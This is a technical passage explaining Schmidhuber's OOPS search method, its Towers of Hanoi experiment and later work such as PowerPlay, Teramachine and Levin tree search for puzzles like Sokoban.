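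Asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement than n-bias-optimality. A program that does nothing for 10^30 steps and then starts Levin search is still asymptotically optimal, because the delay is constant. But if a problem has a solution that has probability 1/2 and takes one step to test, the jump size is only 2 steps. The program takes more than 10^30 steps, so it can't be n-bias-optimal for any n below 5 × 10^29.

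Bias-optimality limits only how much time a search wastes, given its bias. The bias itself may be poor, and a solution to which it assigns low probability still takes a long time to find.

### The method

For each new task, OOPS follows these steps:

1. Set the time limit T to 2.
2. Spend at most T/2 on programs that begin with the latest successful program, testing them on the new task only.
3. Spend at most T/2 on fresh programs, testing them on all tasks so far.
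4. If neither search has succeeded, double T and go back to step 2.
5. Freeze the first program that succeeds, and move on to the next task.

Steps 2 and 3 are both forms of Levin search, so each program gets time in proportion to its probability. In step 2, only the newly added code counts toward that probability, because the old code is already there and doesn't have to be found again. On the first task, there is no earlier program to extend.

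An extension needs testing only on the newest task, so its advantage over a fresh program grows with the number of tasks. If each of ten tasks takes 1,000 steps, a fresh program needs 10,000 steps in total, while an extension needs only 1,000 for the tenth task. If their new code is equally probable, the extension's jump size is a tenth of the fresh program's.

Fresh programs are still necessary because the latest successful program may be hard to extend. In the earlier factoring example, the search may find a program that just prints the stored answer 83. To extend that program, the search would have to add another special case for each new number. A fresh, general factoring program has to pass every earlier test, but its code doesn't get longer as tasks accumulate, so it may eventually be easier to find than the next special case.

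Users who need only a solution to the current task, as in the optimization example, can test fresh programs on that task alone. This avoids the growing computation time of step 3.

### Why an extension can't break earlier solutions

OOPS adds code to a program only when execution reaches the end of the existing code. The additions therefore can't change what the program does on the old tasks, so it is safe to test them on the new task alone.

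Suppose the latest successful program solves tasks 1 and 2. On task 3, it may reach the end of its code without a solution and request another instruction. The search then tries different continuations. If one of them solves task 3, the longer program still solves tasks 1 and 2, because its runs on those tasks end with a solution before they reach the new code.

The same argument applies to every later task. The frozen code can't change, and each old task starts from the same input as before, so the program repeats the same steps. A program may therefore stop requesting code on one task and continue to grow on another.

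### Programs that grow while they run

The basic unit of an OOPS program is a token, which stands for one instruction. An instruction can be as simple as adding two numbers or as complex as running a theorem prover, as long as OOPS can interrupt it and undo its effects.

OOPS runs a program while building it. It chooses the first token and executes it immediately. When execution reaches the first empty position after the existing code, OOPS chooses another token and executes it. A loop can run earlier tokens many times before OOPS chooses a new one.

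OOPS saves a great deal of testing by rejecting every continuation of a program that has already failed. In a language with 73 tokens, a three-token program can be continued to ten tokens in about 1.1 × 10^13 ways. If the third token causes a division by zero, OOPS rejects all these continuations at once.

It also makes extensions possible. Schmidhuber points out in *The New AI* that OOPS needs programs that grow in this way, unlike Levin search and Hutter's algorithm.

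The probability of a program is the product of the probabilities its tokens had when OOPS chose them. If all 73 tokens are always equally likely, each token chosen divides the program's probability by 73, which is equivalent to about 6.2 bits. But the probabilities can depend on the earlier code. In many programming languages, an opening bracket must follow WHILE, so the bracket can have probability 1 and add nothing to the search time. A long program can therefore be quite probable if most of its tokens are predictable.

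### Calling, copying and editing frozen code

Schmidhuber's example language has instructions for using frozen programs. The instruction oldq calls a program by its number, and getq copies it into working memory. Other instructions can insert, move or delete parts of the copy, and another runs the result. These edits don't change the frozen original.

A program needs extra tokens to specify which frozen program to call. The language has tokens for the numbers 0 to 5, so calling program 3 takes two tokens, c3 and oldq. Calling program 11 could take five: c3, by2, by2, dec and oldq. The first four compute 11 by doubling 3 twice and subtracting 1. With 73 equally likely tokens, the three extra tokens make this call about 389,000 times less probable than the call to program 3.

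Schmidhuber therefore expects useful code to become harder to find as the store grows, and many stored programs to deal mainly with how to access and use older ones. For example, a short program with a low number could select the right older program for each kind of task.

### Changing the probabilities of what follows

A running program can also change the probabilities of later tokens. The instruction boostq takes the number of a program that OOPS found earlier and makes that program's tokens more likely.

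Suppose all 73 tokens start with a weight of 1, so that each has probability 1/73. Boostq adds 73 to the weight of each token in the chosen program. If that program consists of four different tokens, each of them now has a weight of 74 out of a total of 365, which is a probability of about 20%. The probability of every other token falls from 1/73 to 1/365.

Boosting makes each later token from the boosted program 14.8 times more probable. But the new program needs two tokens, such as c2 and boostq, to do the boosting, and these reduce its probability by a factor of 73², or 5,329. Three boosted tokens raise the probability by a factor of about 3,200, which isn't enough to offset this reduction. Four raise it by a factor of about 48,000, which makes the whole program 9 times more probable. Each later token from outside the boosted program reduces the gain by a factor of 5.

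The new probabilities apply only to continuations of the program that made the change. If they are unhelpful, they waste that program's share of the time but don't affect other programs. This mechanism was important in Schmidhuber's Towers of Hanoi experiment, which the next section describes.

Solomonoff later wrote that OOPS sets its probabilities by Laplace's rule, which makes a token's probability proportional to one plus the number of its past uses, whatever the context. The boostq instruction does something similar but gives past uses more weight. OOPS doesn't apply any such rule automatically, though. A program can also make its choices depend on context, using other instructions that raise or lower a single token's probability or switch between sets of probabilities. But the search has to find such a program, whereas Solomonoff wanted to build a good prediction method into the machine.

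### Undoing failed programs

Programs under test change memory, and OOPS has to undo the changes before it tries another continuation. Copying the whole memory for each of billions of programs would be too slow. Schmidhuber solves this with a recursive procedure called Try, which treats programs as branches of a tree and explores one branch at a time.

Try receives a program, its probability P, the time t it has used so far and the list of unsolved tasks. It then does the following:

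1. It runs the program on the unsolved tasks in rotation, one instruction at a time, and removes each task that the program solves. Before changing a memory cell for the first time, it saves the old value.
2. It stops if the program causes an error or if t exceeds P · T. If no tasks remain, it freezes the program and reports success.
3. If the program requests another token, Try tests the possible tokens one after another. For each, it calls itself with the longer program and with P multiplied by the probability of the new token.
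4. Before returning, it restores every saved value, including the token probabilities and the list of unsolved tasks.

If a token changes 5 cells in a memory of 3,000, Try restores only those 5. Undoing a program's changes therefore takes at most about as long as making them. Try also keeps the results of the shared beginning while it tests different continuations, so it doesn't have to rerun the beginning for each one.

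The time limit prevents Try from following one branch forever. Suppose T is 2^30, or about a billion, and all 73 tokens are equally likely. Each of the two searches starts with P = 1/2 because it gets half the time. A three-token program can use up to 1,380 steps in total, and a four-token program up to 18. A five-token program would get about a quarter of a step, so Try doesn't run any fifth token until T is larger.

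Running the tasks in rotation also exposes some failures early. If a program would solve nine tasks but soon crashes on the tenth, Try can reject it before finishing the other nine.

### Where the factor of 8 comes from

Suppose a program p solves the current tasks in k steps in total and has probability P(p). A bias-optimal search would solve them within k/P(p) steps. Schmidhuber counts three ways in which OOPS can be slower, each by at most a factor of 2:

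- It gives only half the time to the kind of search that finds p, because the other half goes to the other kind.
- It doesn't know the necessary time limit in advance, so it has to keep doubling T.
- Try has to undo the changes that programs make.

Multiplying these factors gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, so OOPS should take at most 8k/P(p) steps. Schmidhuber therefore calls it 8-bias-optimal.

This count is slightly too low. As the section on Levin search showed, doubling can increase the search time by a factor of 4. In OOPS, p gets enough time once T reaches 2k/P(p), and the first sufficient T can be almost twice that. All phases together can then take almost 8k/P(p) steps, and undoing changes can double this to 16k/P(p). Solomonoff also counted the doubling as a single factor of 2 in his 1979 notes.

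The difference between 8 and 16 matters little in practice. Neither figure includes overhead such as measuring time and switching between tasks, and Schmidhuber expected the total slowdown on ordinary computers to be a factor of less than 100. Both factors are the same for every problem and program, unlike 1/P(p).

### What the guarantee is relative to

The guarantee compares OOPS with a bias-optimal search that has the same initial probabilities and the same frozen code. A search with a better language or more useful stored programs could be much faster than OOPS.

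Adding frozen code doesn't make existing programs less probable. Before OOPS has stored program 3, any program that calls it fails. Afterward, the same tokens have the same probability, but the call works. Programs that never use program 3 keep their probabilities too, because OOPS doesn't add a new token to the language for each stored program. Adaptive Levin search, by contrast, raises the probability of successful programs and lowers the probability of all others, which can slow later searches.

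The guarantee also covers only one task at a time. OOPS freezes the first successful program, even if a slightly longer one would be much more useful later. For a factoring task, it may store a program that just prints 83 when a general factoring program would have made the next ten tasks easy. Each search would still be near-bias-optimal given the code stored so far, but the whole series could take far longer than necessary. OOPS also doesn't choose the order of the tasks, which matters for the same reason.

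### When stored code helps and when it doesn't

Suppose the shortest program that solves a new task from scratch has 24 tokens, and 22 of them do the same job as frozen program 3. A program that calls program 3 has only four tokens, two for the call and two for the rest, so it is 20 tokens shorter. Assume that all 73 tokens are equally likely, that each program takes 1,000 steps to run all its tests, and that the computer performs 10^9 steps a second. The table uses the bound 16k/P(p).

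| New program | Tokens | Bound on search time |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 24 | about 3 × 10^32 years |
| Calls program 3 | 4 | about 8 minutes |
| Calls the same code, stored as program 11 | 7 | about 5.6 years |

Saving 20 tokens reduces the bound by a factor of 73^20, or about 2 × 10^37. Search time also depends heavily on how easily the stored code can be accessed. In the last row, three extra tokens lengthen the search from minutes to years, although the stored program is the same.

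If the latest successful program already solves the new task, it needs no new tokens. Suppose the program takes 1,000 steps. It gets enough time when T reaches 2,048, and the earlier phases take at most 2,046 steps in total. OOPS therefore solves the task within about 3,046 steps, not counting the time spent undoing changes.

Suppose that none of the stored code is useful, and that the easiest solution is a new program of 5 tokens that needs 1,000 steps. The user wants only the current task solved, so OOPS doesn't test the program on earlier tasks. The bound is about 9.2 hours. If OOPS didn't reserve half of its time for extensions, the bound would be 4.6 hours, so the useless code slows the search by at most a factor of 2. This limit is the same whether OOPS has stored one program or a thousand, because it reserves time for extending only the latest one.

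The ability to reuse code has another drawback, which doesn't appear in the guarantee because it is part of the initial bias. Four of the tokens in Schmidhuber's language (oldq, getq, insq and boostq) exist specifically to use frozen programs. Removing them would leave 69 tokens, each slightly more likely than before. A 5-token program that doesn't use the four would become about 1.3 times as probable, and a 20-token program about 3 times as probable.

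## What did the OOPS experiments show, and what came of them?

In Schmidhuber's main experiment, OOPS solved 60 tasks in about four days on an ordinary PC, ending with the 30-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle. Training on easier tasks seems to have helped a lot, but he calculated the thousandfold speedup he claimed from a single run, and it depends on help he built in by hand. Later systems generated their own tasks or kept what they learned in long-term memory, but only on small problems.

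### Sixty tasks in four days

Schmidhuber wrote an interpreter for a language with 73 instructions, modeled on FORTH. FORTH is a compact programming language whose instructions take their inputs from a stack, a list from which the last item added is the first removed. The interpreter ran between one and two million steps a second on a 1.5 GHz PC.

In the first 30 tasks, OOPS had to find programs that write n ones followed by n twos. Task 1 required a program that writes 12, task 2 required one that writes 12 when n = 1 and 1122 when n = 2, and so on up to n = 30. In the other 30 tasks, task n required a program that solves the Towers of Hanoi for every number of disks up to n. Moving n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so 30 disks need more than a billion. OOPS got no credit for partial solutions.

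Without the first set of tasks, a week of search produced no program for more than three disks. With it, the run went as follows:

| Solved so far | Total steps | Program found |
|---|---|---|
| Ones and twos, n = 1 | 480,000 | 2 tokens |
| n up to 2 | 10 million | extended to 6 tokens |
| n up to 3 | 100 million | extended to 11 tokens |
| n up to 4 | 2.85 billion | extended to 19 tokens |
| n up to 5 | 3 billion | extended to 26 tokens |
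| n up to 6 | 30.7 billion (0.3 days) | fresh, 5 tokens, works for every n |
| Hanoi, 1 disk | 30.7 billion | fresh, 1 token |
| Up to 2 disks | 260 billion | fresh, 8 tokens |
| Up to 3 disks | 541 billion (3 days) | fresh, 10 tokens, works for any number of disks |
| Up to 30 disks | 679 billion (4 days) | no new code |

For the first five tasks, OOPS kept patching the same program. At n = 6, a fresh program that passed all six tests took less search time to find than another patch. This new program solved the remaining 24 tasks of the first set in about 20 milliseconds. According to Schmidhuber, the search for it did not benefit from the five earlier solutions.

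The general Hanoi program uses the standard recursive method. To move n disks, it moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the n − 1 on top of it. The last 27 tasks needed no further code, but they took about 138 billion steps because the program had to carry out all the moves.

In total, OOPS tested about 94 billion program beginnings and executed fewer than four instructions for each on average. Schmidhuber points out that the whole run took only 20 times as long as the finished program needs for 30 disks. The ratio is this small mostly because Hanoi solutions are so long. The program's running time roughly doubles with each disk, so it needs only about 30,000 steps for 10 disks, and finding the program took some 17 million times as long.

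He also compares OOPS with earlier methods. Reinforcement learning had reached three disks, a system that learned rules had reached five, and planning programs tended to fail beyond 15. But the planners searched through sequences of moves, using only the actions the puzzle required, whereas OOPS searched through programs in a language with ready-made instructions for recursion.

### Where the factor of 1,000 comes from

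The ten tokens of the Hanoi program are:

c3 dec boostq defnp c4 calltp c3 c5 calltp endnp

The first three tokens compute the number 2 and boost the tokens of the second frozen program, "defnp c1 calltp c2 endnp", which is the general solver for ones and twos. The Hanoi program never calls this solver, but four of the Hanoi program's last seven tokens (defnp, endnp and calltp twice) also occur in it, so the boost makes them easier to find.

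Before the Hanoi tasks, Schmidhuber had already boosted six tokens by hand: c3, c4, c5, by2, dec and boostq. Each had a weight of 74, and the other 67 tokens had a weight of 1, for a total of 511. The program's first three tokens boost five more, which raises the total to 876. The probability of the whole program is therefore

(74/511)³ · (74/876)⁷ ≈ 9.3 × 10^(-11)

The last seven tokens would solve the puzzle by themselves. Without the boost from the earlier solution, their probability is

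(74/511)³ · (1/511)⁴ ≈ 4.5 × 10^(-14)

This is about 2,100 times lower. Without any boosts, the seven tokens have the probability of about 9 × 10^(-14) mentioned earlier, which is about 1,000 times lower. Schmidhuber concludes that training made the search about 1,000 times faster, saving several years.

These are ratios of calculated probabilities for one program, found in one run. The search without training could have found a different solver first. The only measured comparison is between the successful run, which took about three days, and the search without training, which failed after a week. This shows only that training made the search more than twice as fast.

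The calculation also leaves out how much the gain depends on the hand-made boosts. If all 73 tokens had started out equally likely, the ten-token program would have had a probability of about 2.5 × 10^(-17). Replacing "c3 dec" with the single token c2 would have raised this to 1.8 × 10^(-15), still 50 times less than the probability of the seven-token solver without any training. The earlier solution would have been useless to OOPS in this form, because adding the tokens needed to boost it would have lowered the probability more than the boost raised it.

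### Help supplied by hand

The boosts were only part of the help. Schmidhuber acknowledges that he gave the system "substantial prior bias", including:

- **Numbering.** The five instructions specific to the tasks had the numbers 1 to 5, so a single token such as c3 could refer to one of them.
- **Changing the boosts.** He boosted c1 and c2 for the first set, then undid this and boosted c3, c4 and c5 for the second.
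- **Symbols for the pegs.** Each Hanoi task came with the numbers 1, 2 and 3 for the source, spare and destination pegs, as well as the number of disks.
- **Puzzle instructions.** One instruction moves a disk from the source to the destination, and two others swap the roles of pegs. The Hanoi program uses each of the three once.
- **The tasks and their order.** He chose a first set whose general solution is recursive, as in the Hanoi puzzle.

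The language also contained much of the recursion, so OOPS only had to discover how to fill in a template for recursive procedures. The instruction defnp begins a procedure that stops if its last input is 0 and otherwise subtracts 1 from it. Calltp makes the procedure call itself, and endnp completes the procedure and runs it. Schmidhuber wrote all three by hand from simpler instructions. Without them, the seven-token solver would have about 39 tokens, and with 70 equally likely instructions its probability would be about 10^(-72).

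Restricting the language to the seven necessary instructions, as in the earlier example, makes the solver about 13,000 times more probable than training in the full language did. Schmidhuber says OOPS could use such a language to solve the 10-disk puzzle in less than an hour without solving easier tasks first. He adds that the experiment was meant to illustrate how OOPS works, not to find the best bias for these problems. He also made his claims more modest. In the preprint's abstract, he called OOPS "the fastest general way of solving one task after another", while in the journal version he says it is time-optimal "in a certain sense".

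### What OOPS can't do

OOPS gets its speedup from information that a teacher puts into the sequence of tasks. It doesn't invent easier tasks itself. Given a single hard problem, it may happen to test programs that solve useful subproblems, but nothing causes it to store them before it has solved the whole problem.

Schmidhuber concedes that solving badly chosen intermediate tasks may take longer than solving the final task directly. The factor of 2 from the previous section limits how much useless stored code can slow the next search, but not the time already spent finding that code.

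OOPS can undo a failed program's effects on a simulated robot arm, but not on a real one. If a real arm knocks over a cup, the next program starts from a different situation.

Another limitation is that OOPS searches for what would have worked on past tasks and does not predict future ones. Schmidhuber gives the example of an agent that can open one of two boxes in each trial. In trial n, the left box contains 100n Swiss francs and the right box 2^n. The left box contains more in each of the first nine trials, so a search for the best strategy so far would choose it again in trial 10, when it contains 1,000 francs and the right box contains 1,024. He suggests using two copies of OOPS, one to find programs that predict the environment and another to find actions that do well according to those predictions.

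### The no-free-lunch objection

The no-free-lunch theorems state that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems of a certain kind. They seem to imply that learning from earlier tasks can't help on average. Schmidhuber relates them to an older result that, for most pairs of long strings, knowing one string doesn't allow a shorter program for computing the other. If solutions were random strings, old ones would almost never help to find new ones.

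Schmidhuber replies that the theorems assume a finite set of equally likely problems. No uniform distribution exists over infinitely many problems, and real tasks aren't equally likely even when their number is finite. Teachers choose exercises with similar solutions, and in optimization the next task is often to improve on the last answer. He thinks that the problems people find interesting are usually related to what they already know.

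This answers the objection that learning from earlier tasks can't work in general, but it doesn't show that the tasks in a particular sequence have enough in common for OOPS to benefit. The two sets of tasks in the experiment did have enough in common, but Schmidhuber had picked the first set to teach the system about recursion.

### PowerPlay, which invents its own tasks

In *POWERPLAY*, Schmidhuber (2011) proposed a way to do without the teacher. PowerPlay searches for a new task and a change to the current problem solver at the same time. It accepts the first pair it finds where the old solver fails the new task and the changed solver solves both the new task and all earlier ones. A new task can also be to solve an old one with less time or memory.

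Searching for pairs of tasks and solvers need not be harder than searching for solvers alone, because PowerPlay can choose tasks that are easy to solve. In the version based on OOPS, each candidate program has three parts, which invent a task, modify a copy of the solver and check the result. When a candidate succeeds, PowerPlay stores the program, the task and the new solver so that later candidates can use them.

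The solver could eventually take part in this search. Schmidhuber suggests giving it a description of PowerPlay's next goal and letting it propose both the task and its own modification. He also warns against running a general version on networked computers where it could acquire more resources, because it would keep changing in ways that are hard to predict.

The first experiments used neural networks instead of the FORTH-like language. *First Experiments with POWERPLAY* (Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2012) began with a small network that labels points in a square as 0 or 1. The boundary between the labels started roughly straight and became more and more curved as the system invented points that the current network got wrong.

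In the second experiment, a network with 80 main neurons moved a small window over a photograph of the city of Lugano. In 8 hours on a PC, it learned solutions to 340 tasks of its own. Of these, 67 were new skills, and the other 273 simplified the network or made it do less work on old tasks. The network had 1,120 connections, and a new skill changed an average of 2.9 of them, although the search tried changing up to 15 at a time. Smaller changes tend to affect fewer old skills, so they take less time to check.

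These tasks were easy by design. Each consisted of a few input numbers and the internal state in which the network stopped. If the old network didn't stop in time on some new inputs, the search changed a few connections at random until the network stopped in time and still reproduced all the earlier end states. Whatever state it stopped in became the new task's goal.

Srivastava and colleagues gave the network no outside tasks. They left it to future work to test whether practicing this way helps a system learn a user's tasks faster. Schmidhuber had conceded that self-invented tasks may even slow the search for solutions to some outside tasks. PowerPlay can therefore train a system without a teacher, but the experiments don't show that it does so as well as a good teacher would. PowerPlay is also greedy, always taking the next task that is quickest to find and check, so a long series of easy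 tasks can delay harder and more useful ones.

### Özkural's long-term memory

*Teraflop-scale Incremental Machine Learning* (Özkural, 2011) presents Teramachine, which can be seen as an extension of OOPS. It generates Scheme programs from a grammar whose rules have probabilities. Its updates to the grammar carry over to later tasks, unlike the temporary boosts in OOPS. It also gives the newest solution a probability of 1/2 among all stored solutions, so a later program can call it without becoming much less probable. This partly avoids OOPS's difficulty in finding the right program in a growing store.

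Özkural ran the same tasks with and without these updates, which gives the direct comparison that the Hanoi experiment lacks. The tasks were to invert x, 1/x and the square root of x. On 144 processor cores, they took 17.25 seconds without updates and 9.98 seconds with them. For the square root, the updates made the solution about 7 times more probable and cut the search time from 9.57 seconds to 4.28. These measured gains are far less than a factor of 1,000. The problems were also tiny, and even the hardest solution was equivalent to only about 17 bits after training.

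*Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011) reports a somewhat larger test of the same approach, in which six simple problems took 245.1 seconds at half a trillion operations a second, or more than 10^14 operations in total. Özkural's desktop system Gigamachine also solved only toy problems. The Gigamachine paper dates from 2017 but probably describes an earlier stage of the work, because it lists as unfinished a method for learning programming idioms that Teramachine already had.

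In 2004, Schmidhuber and two colleagues also applied OOPS to planning the movements of simulated robots. None of these projects replicated the Hanoi experiment. PowerPlay's experiments replaced the FORTH-like programs with neural networks, and Özkural used a different language and stored solutions differently, so their results can't confirm the thousandfold speedup.

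## How did Levin search become a practical search method?

Levin search became practical when researchers stopped searching all programs and began searching sequences of moves in a particular puzzle. A learned policy guides the search by giving each possible next move a probability. The main method, Levin tree search, solves puzzles such as Sokoban and Rubik's Cube after expanding hundreds or thousands of positions. It keeps a version of Levin's bound, in which the search time is at most the solution's length divided by the probability the policy gives it. But it is no longer universal, and it is fast only if the policy is good.

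### Adaptive Levin search

Marco Wiering and Schmidhuber took an early step in 1996 with adaptive Levin search, which learns the bias from experience. Each successful program raises the probabilities of the instructions it contains. They used Levin search to solve mazes in which an agent can't observe its exact position. These mazes had many more positions and obstacles than those earlier methods had solved. The programs could use only maze-specific instructions and a jump instruction, so the search wasn't universal.

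A simple update rule of this kind keeps a separate set of instruction probabilities for each position in the program. If the successful program has an instruction with probability P at some position, the rule raises P to P + γ(1 − P), where the learning rate γ is between 0 and 1. It multiplies the probabilities of all other instructions at that position by 1 − γ, so the probabilities still sum to 1.

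Suppose there are ten equally likely instructions, γ is 0.5 and a program of five instructions succeeds. The probability of each instruction it used rises from 0.1 to 0.55, which raises the probability of the whole program from 0.00001 to about 0.05. The search would therefore find it about 5,000 times faster next time.

But if the same program succeeds ten times in a row, the probability of every other instruction falls to about 0.0001. A program of five such instructions is then about 10^15 times less probable than at the start. If the next task needs such a program, the search has overfitted to the earlier tasks. It is still near-bias-optimal for its current probabilities, but it can be arbitrarily many times slower than a search with the original ones. Reserving half the time for a search with the original probabilities would limit this slowdown to a factor of 2.

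*Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) combined adaptive Levin search with a method for undoing bad updates. The success-story algorithm keeps a change only if the system has earned rewards faster since making it. If a system earned one reward a minute before an update and 0.8 afterward, the algorithm restores the old probabilities. It can remove a harmful update once there is evidence of harm, but it doesn't bound the time lost until then. Schmidhuber later criticized the earlier ways of adjusting probabilities as heuristic, suboptimal and prone to overfitting, and offered OOPS as the remedy.

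### From programs to paths

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto goal squares in a small warehouse. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable. The possible sequences of moves form a tree. Its root is the starting position, and each child adds one move to its parent's sequence. The verifier checks whether every box is on a goal square.

A policy, usually a neural network, takes a position as input and gives each move a probability. The probability π of a node is the product of the probabilities of the moves leading to it, and its depth d is the number of those moves. Expanding a node means checking whether it is a solution and, if not, generating its children.

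*Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues, 2018) introduced Levin tree search (LTS), which always expands the available node with the lowest d/π, where d is the node's depth and π is its probability under the policy. Levin search in effect ranks programs by running time divided by probability, and LTS replaces running time with depth.

Depth has to be part of the cost, because always expanding the most probable node can fail. Suppose there are two first moves, each with probability 1/2. One leads to an endless corridor, where each position has only one next move, and the other leads to a region with many branches. Every node in the corridor keeps the probability 1/2, while the probabilities in the other region fall to 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A search by probability alone would follow the corridor forever. With LTS, the cost of the corridor's nodes rises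 with depth, so the search eventually expands nodes in the other region.

### The bound on expansions

If a solution has depth d and probability π, LTS expands at most d/π nodes, not counting the root, before it finds a solution. (The 2018 paper counts the root as depth 1, which makes its bound slightly larger.)

The proof takes four steps:

1. Let c be the solution's cost, d/π. A node's cost is never lower than its parent's, so LTS expands nodes in order of cost. Every node it expands up to and including the solution therefore has cost at most c.
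2. These nodes form a tree. Call a node in it a leaf if none of its children are in the tree. Every node other than the root lies on a path from the root to some leaf, so the number of nodes is at most the sum of the leaves' depths.
3. A leaf's depth is its cost times its probability, which is at most c times its probability.
4. No leaf is the beginning of another, so their probabilities sum to at most 1. The sum of the leaves' depths is therefore at most c.

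The last step is the Kraft inequality again, with sequences of moves in place of programs.

The bound depends strongly on how much probability the policy gives to each correct move:

| Depth of solution | Probability of each correct move | Bound on expansions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 10,240 |
| 10 | 0.9 | about 29 |
| 50 | 0.9 | about 9,700 |
| 50 | 0.98 | about 137 |

### What remains of Levin's guarantee

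The bound holds for any policy, whether a person wrote it or a network learned it, and LTS doesn't need the solution's depth or probability as input. A wrong policy can't make LTS return a wrong answer, because the goal test checks every solution. These properties carry over from Levin search.

However, the guarantee now covers only paths in the same search tree instead of all programs, and LTS needs an exact model of what each move does. Its solution is also a list of moves, which can't contain a loop. OOPS solved the 30-disk Towers of Hanoi with a ten-token program, but LTS would have to list more than a billion moves. Even if a policy gave every correct move a probability of 0.999, the full list would have a probability below 10^(-466,000).

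LTS loses asymptotic optimality for the same reason. In Levin search, one program of fixed length can solve problems of every size, so its slowdown factor stays constant. In LTS, longer solutions usually have lower probabilities. If each correct move has probability 0.9, every ten extra moves multiply 1/π by about 2.9. To avoid exponential growth, the policy's error per move has to shrink as solutions get longer. For instance, if the error per move is 1/d for a solution at depth d, the whole path has a probability of about 0.37, and the bound is about 2.7d.

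The bound counts expansions rather than computing time. If the policy is a large network, each expansion can be slow.

### When random restarts do better

LTS searches systematically, which is a disadvantage when there are many solutions and each is improbable. For such problems, Orseau and colleagues proposed LubyTS, which samples a path from the policy and starts again if it finds no solution within a set number of moves. The limits follow the sequence 1, 2, 1, 4, 1, 2, 1, 8 and so on, adapted from a restart schedule by Michael Luby and colleagues, so long attempts are rarer than short ones.

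For any depth d, let π_d be the total probability of all solutions within d moves. The expected number of expansions is at most

d + (d/π_d) · (log₂(d/π_d) + 6.1)

Suppose every position has two equally likely moves, and half of the nodes at depth 20 are solutions. LTS has to expand all of the shallower nodes, about a million, before it reaches a solution. For LubyTS, π_d is 1/2, and the bound on the expected number of expansions is about 477.

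With only one solution at depth 20, the comparison reverses. LTS needs at most about 2 million expansions, while the bound for LubyTS is about 640 million. LubyTS repeats work because it keeps no record of failed attempts, but it saves memory by storing only the current path. LTS stores every node it has generated, but it can then skip a position it has already reached by a path at least as probable.

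### A thousand levels of Sokoban

Orseau and colleagues tested LTS and LubyTS on 1,000 computer-generated Sokoban levels, each with four boxes on a 10 × 10 grid. They first trained a network by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy to earn more reward. The best network solved about 65% of levels with a single sampled path. They compared both methods with LAMA, a planning program that works on many kinds of problem without training.

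| Method | Levels solved | Total expansions | Average solution length |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTS with equally likely moves | 88 | 94.4 million | 19 |
| LubyTS, 512 attempts per level, 1% noise | 896 | 10.7 million | 50.7 |
| LTS | 1,000 | 6.6 million | 39.8 |
| LTS with 1% noise | 1,000 | 5.0 million | 39.5 |
| LAMA | 1,000 | 3.2 million | 51.6 |

The search depended heavily on the learned policy. Without it, LTS solved fewer than 9% of the levels when limited to 100,000 expansions per level (first row).

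LTS needed about twice as many expansions as LAMA in total, but nearly all of the excess came from two levels. On the other 998, LTS used about 2.7 million expansions and LAMA about 3.1 million. LTS probably needed so many on those two because its network learned only from levels it could solve with one sampled path, and so guided the search poorly on the hardest ones.

Adding noise helps in such cases. The noisy policy takes 99% of its probability from the network and divides the remaining 1% equally among the four moves. A move that the network gives zero probability then has a probability of 0.0025, so it multiplies the bound by 400 instead of making the solution unreachable. On a 40-move solution that the network predicts well, the noise raises the bound by at most about 50%.

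The totals don't include training, which took 3.5 billion steps, several hundred times as many as the tests took. Whether training saves steps overall depends on how many levels someone wants to solve.

### Adding an estimate of the remaining distance

LTS does not estimate how far a node is from a solution. Many planning programs do, with a heuristic function h that approximates the number of moves still needed. A* search, the best-known example, ranks nodes by d + h but does not use a policy.

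*Policy-Guided Heuristic Search with Guarantees* (Orseau and Lelis, 2021) combined a policy π with a heuristic h. The simpler version of the method, PHS_h, ranks nodes by (d + h)/π. If h never overestimates the remaining distance, its bound is never worse than that of LTS and can be much better.

This version still ignores the fact that the remaining moves will lower the probability further. The second version, PHS*, assumes that they will have the same average probability as the moves so far, and ranks nodes by

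(d + h) / π^(1 + h/d)

Suppose two nodes are at depth 10, every move leading to them has probability 0.9, and one is 10 moves from a solution while the other is 40. LTS gives both a score of about 29, where lower scores are searched first. PHS_h gives them scores of 57 and 143, while PHS* gives 165 and about 9,700. PHS* favors the closer node far more strongly than PHS_h does, but a misleading heuristic can make it slower than LTS.

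Orseau and Lelis also proved that the LTS bound is nearly the best possible for a search guided only by a policy. For any search method and any policy whose probabilities sum to 1 at each node, there is a tree in which the method must do almost as much work as the bound allows.

In the experiments, the methods started without any knowledge of the puzzles. In each round, a method tried all the training problems under a limit on expansions, then trained its network on the solutions it found. If it solved no new problem, the limit doubled. The system improves its own bias this way, but not its search or training procedures.

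The three test puzzles were Sokoban, a path-drawing puzzle from the video game *The Witness*, and the 24-puzzle, in which numbered tiles slide around a 5 × 5 grid. PHS* was the only method that solved all 1,000 test problems for each puzzle. PUCT, the search method behind the Go program AlphaGo, solved only 229 Sokoban levels and none of the 24-puzzles. LTS solved all the problems in the first two puzzles but only 9 of the 24-puzzles. On the 24-puzzle, however, a weighted form of A* with no policy needed fewer expansions than PHS*, 1,990 on average compared with 2,867.

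### Making the policy easier to train

The LTS bound can also be used to train a policy. The sum of d/π over a set of known solutions is an upper bound on the total time LTS needs to find them, so training can minimize this sum directly. With a neural network, however, training may stop at a local minimum that is far from the best solution.

*Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2023) replaced the network with a simpler policy that makes the sum convex. A convex function is shaped like a bowl, so any point that is lowest among its neighbors is lowest overall.

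Their policy consists of many contexts, each covering a small part of the position, such as the square to the player's left. Each context has a score for every move. To find the probability of a move, the policy adds up the move's scores in all contexts that match the position, raises e to that total, and divides by the sum of the same quantity over all moves.

The convexity follows from a short calculation. Suppose there are two moves, Up and Down, with total scores u and v. Then

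π(Up) = e^u / (e^u + e^v), so 1/π(Up) = 1 + e^(v − u)

The exponent is a difference of scores, and e raised to such a difference is a convex function of the scores. For a path, 1/π is the product of one such expression per move. Multiplying out this product gives a sum of exponentials whose exponents are again sums and differences of scores. Every term is convex, so the sum is too, and it stays convex when multiplied by d or added to the sums for other paths.

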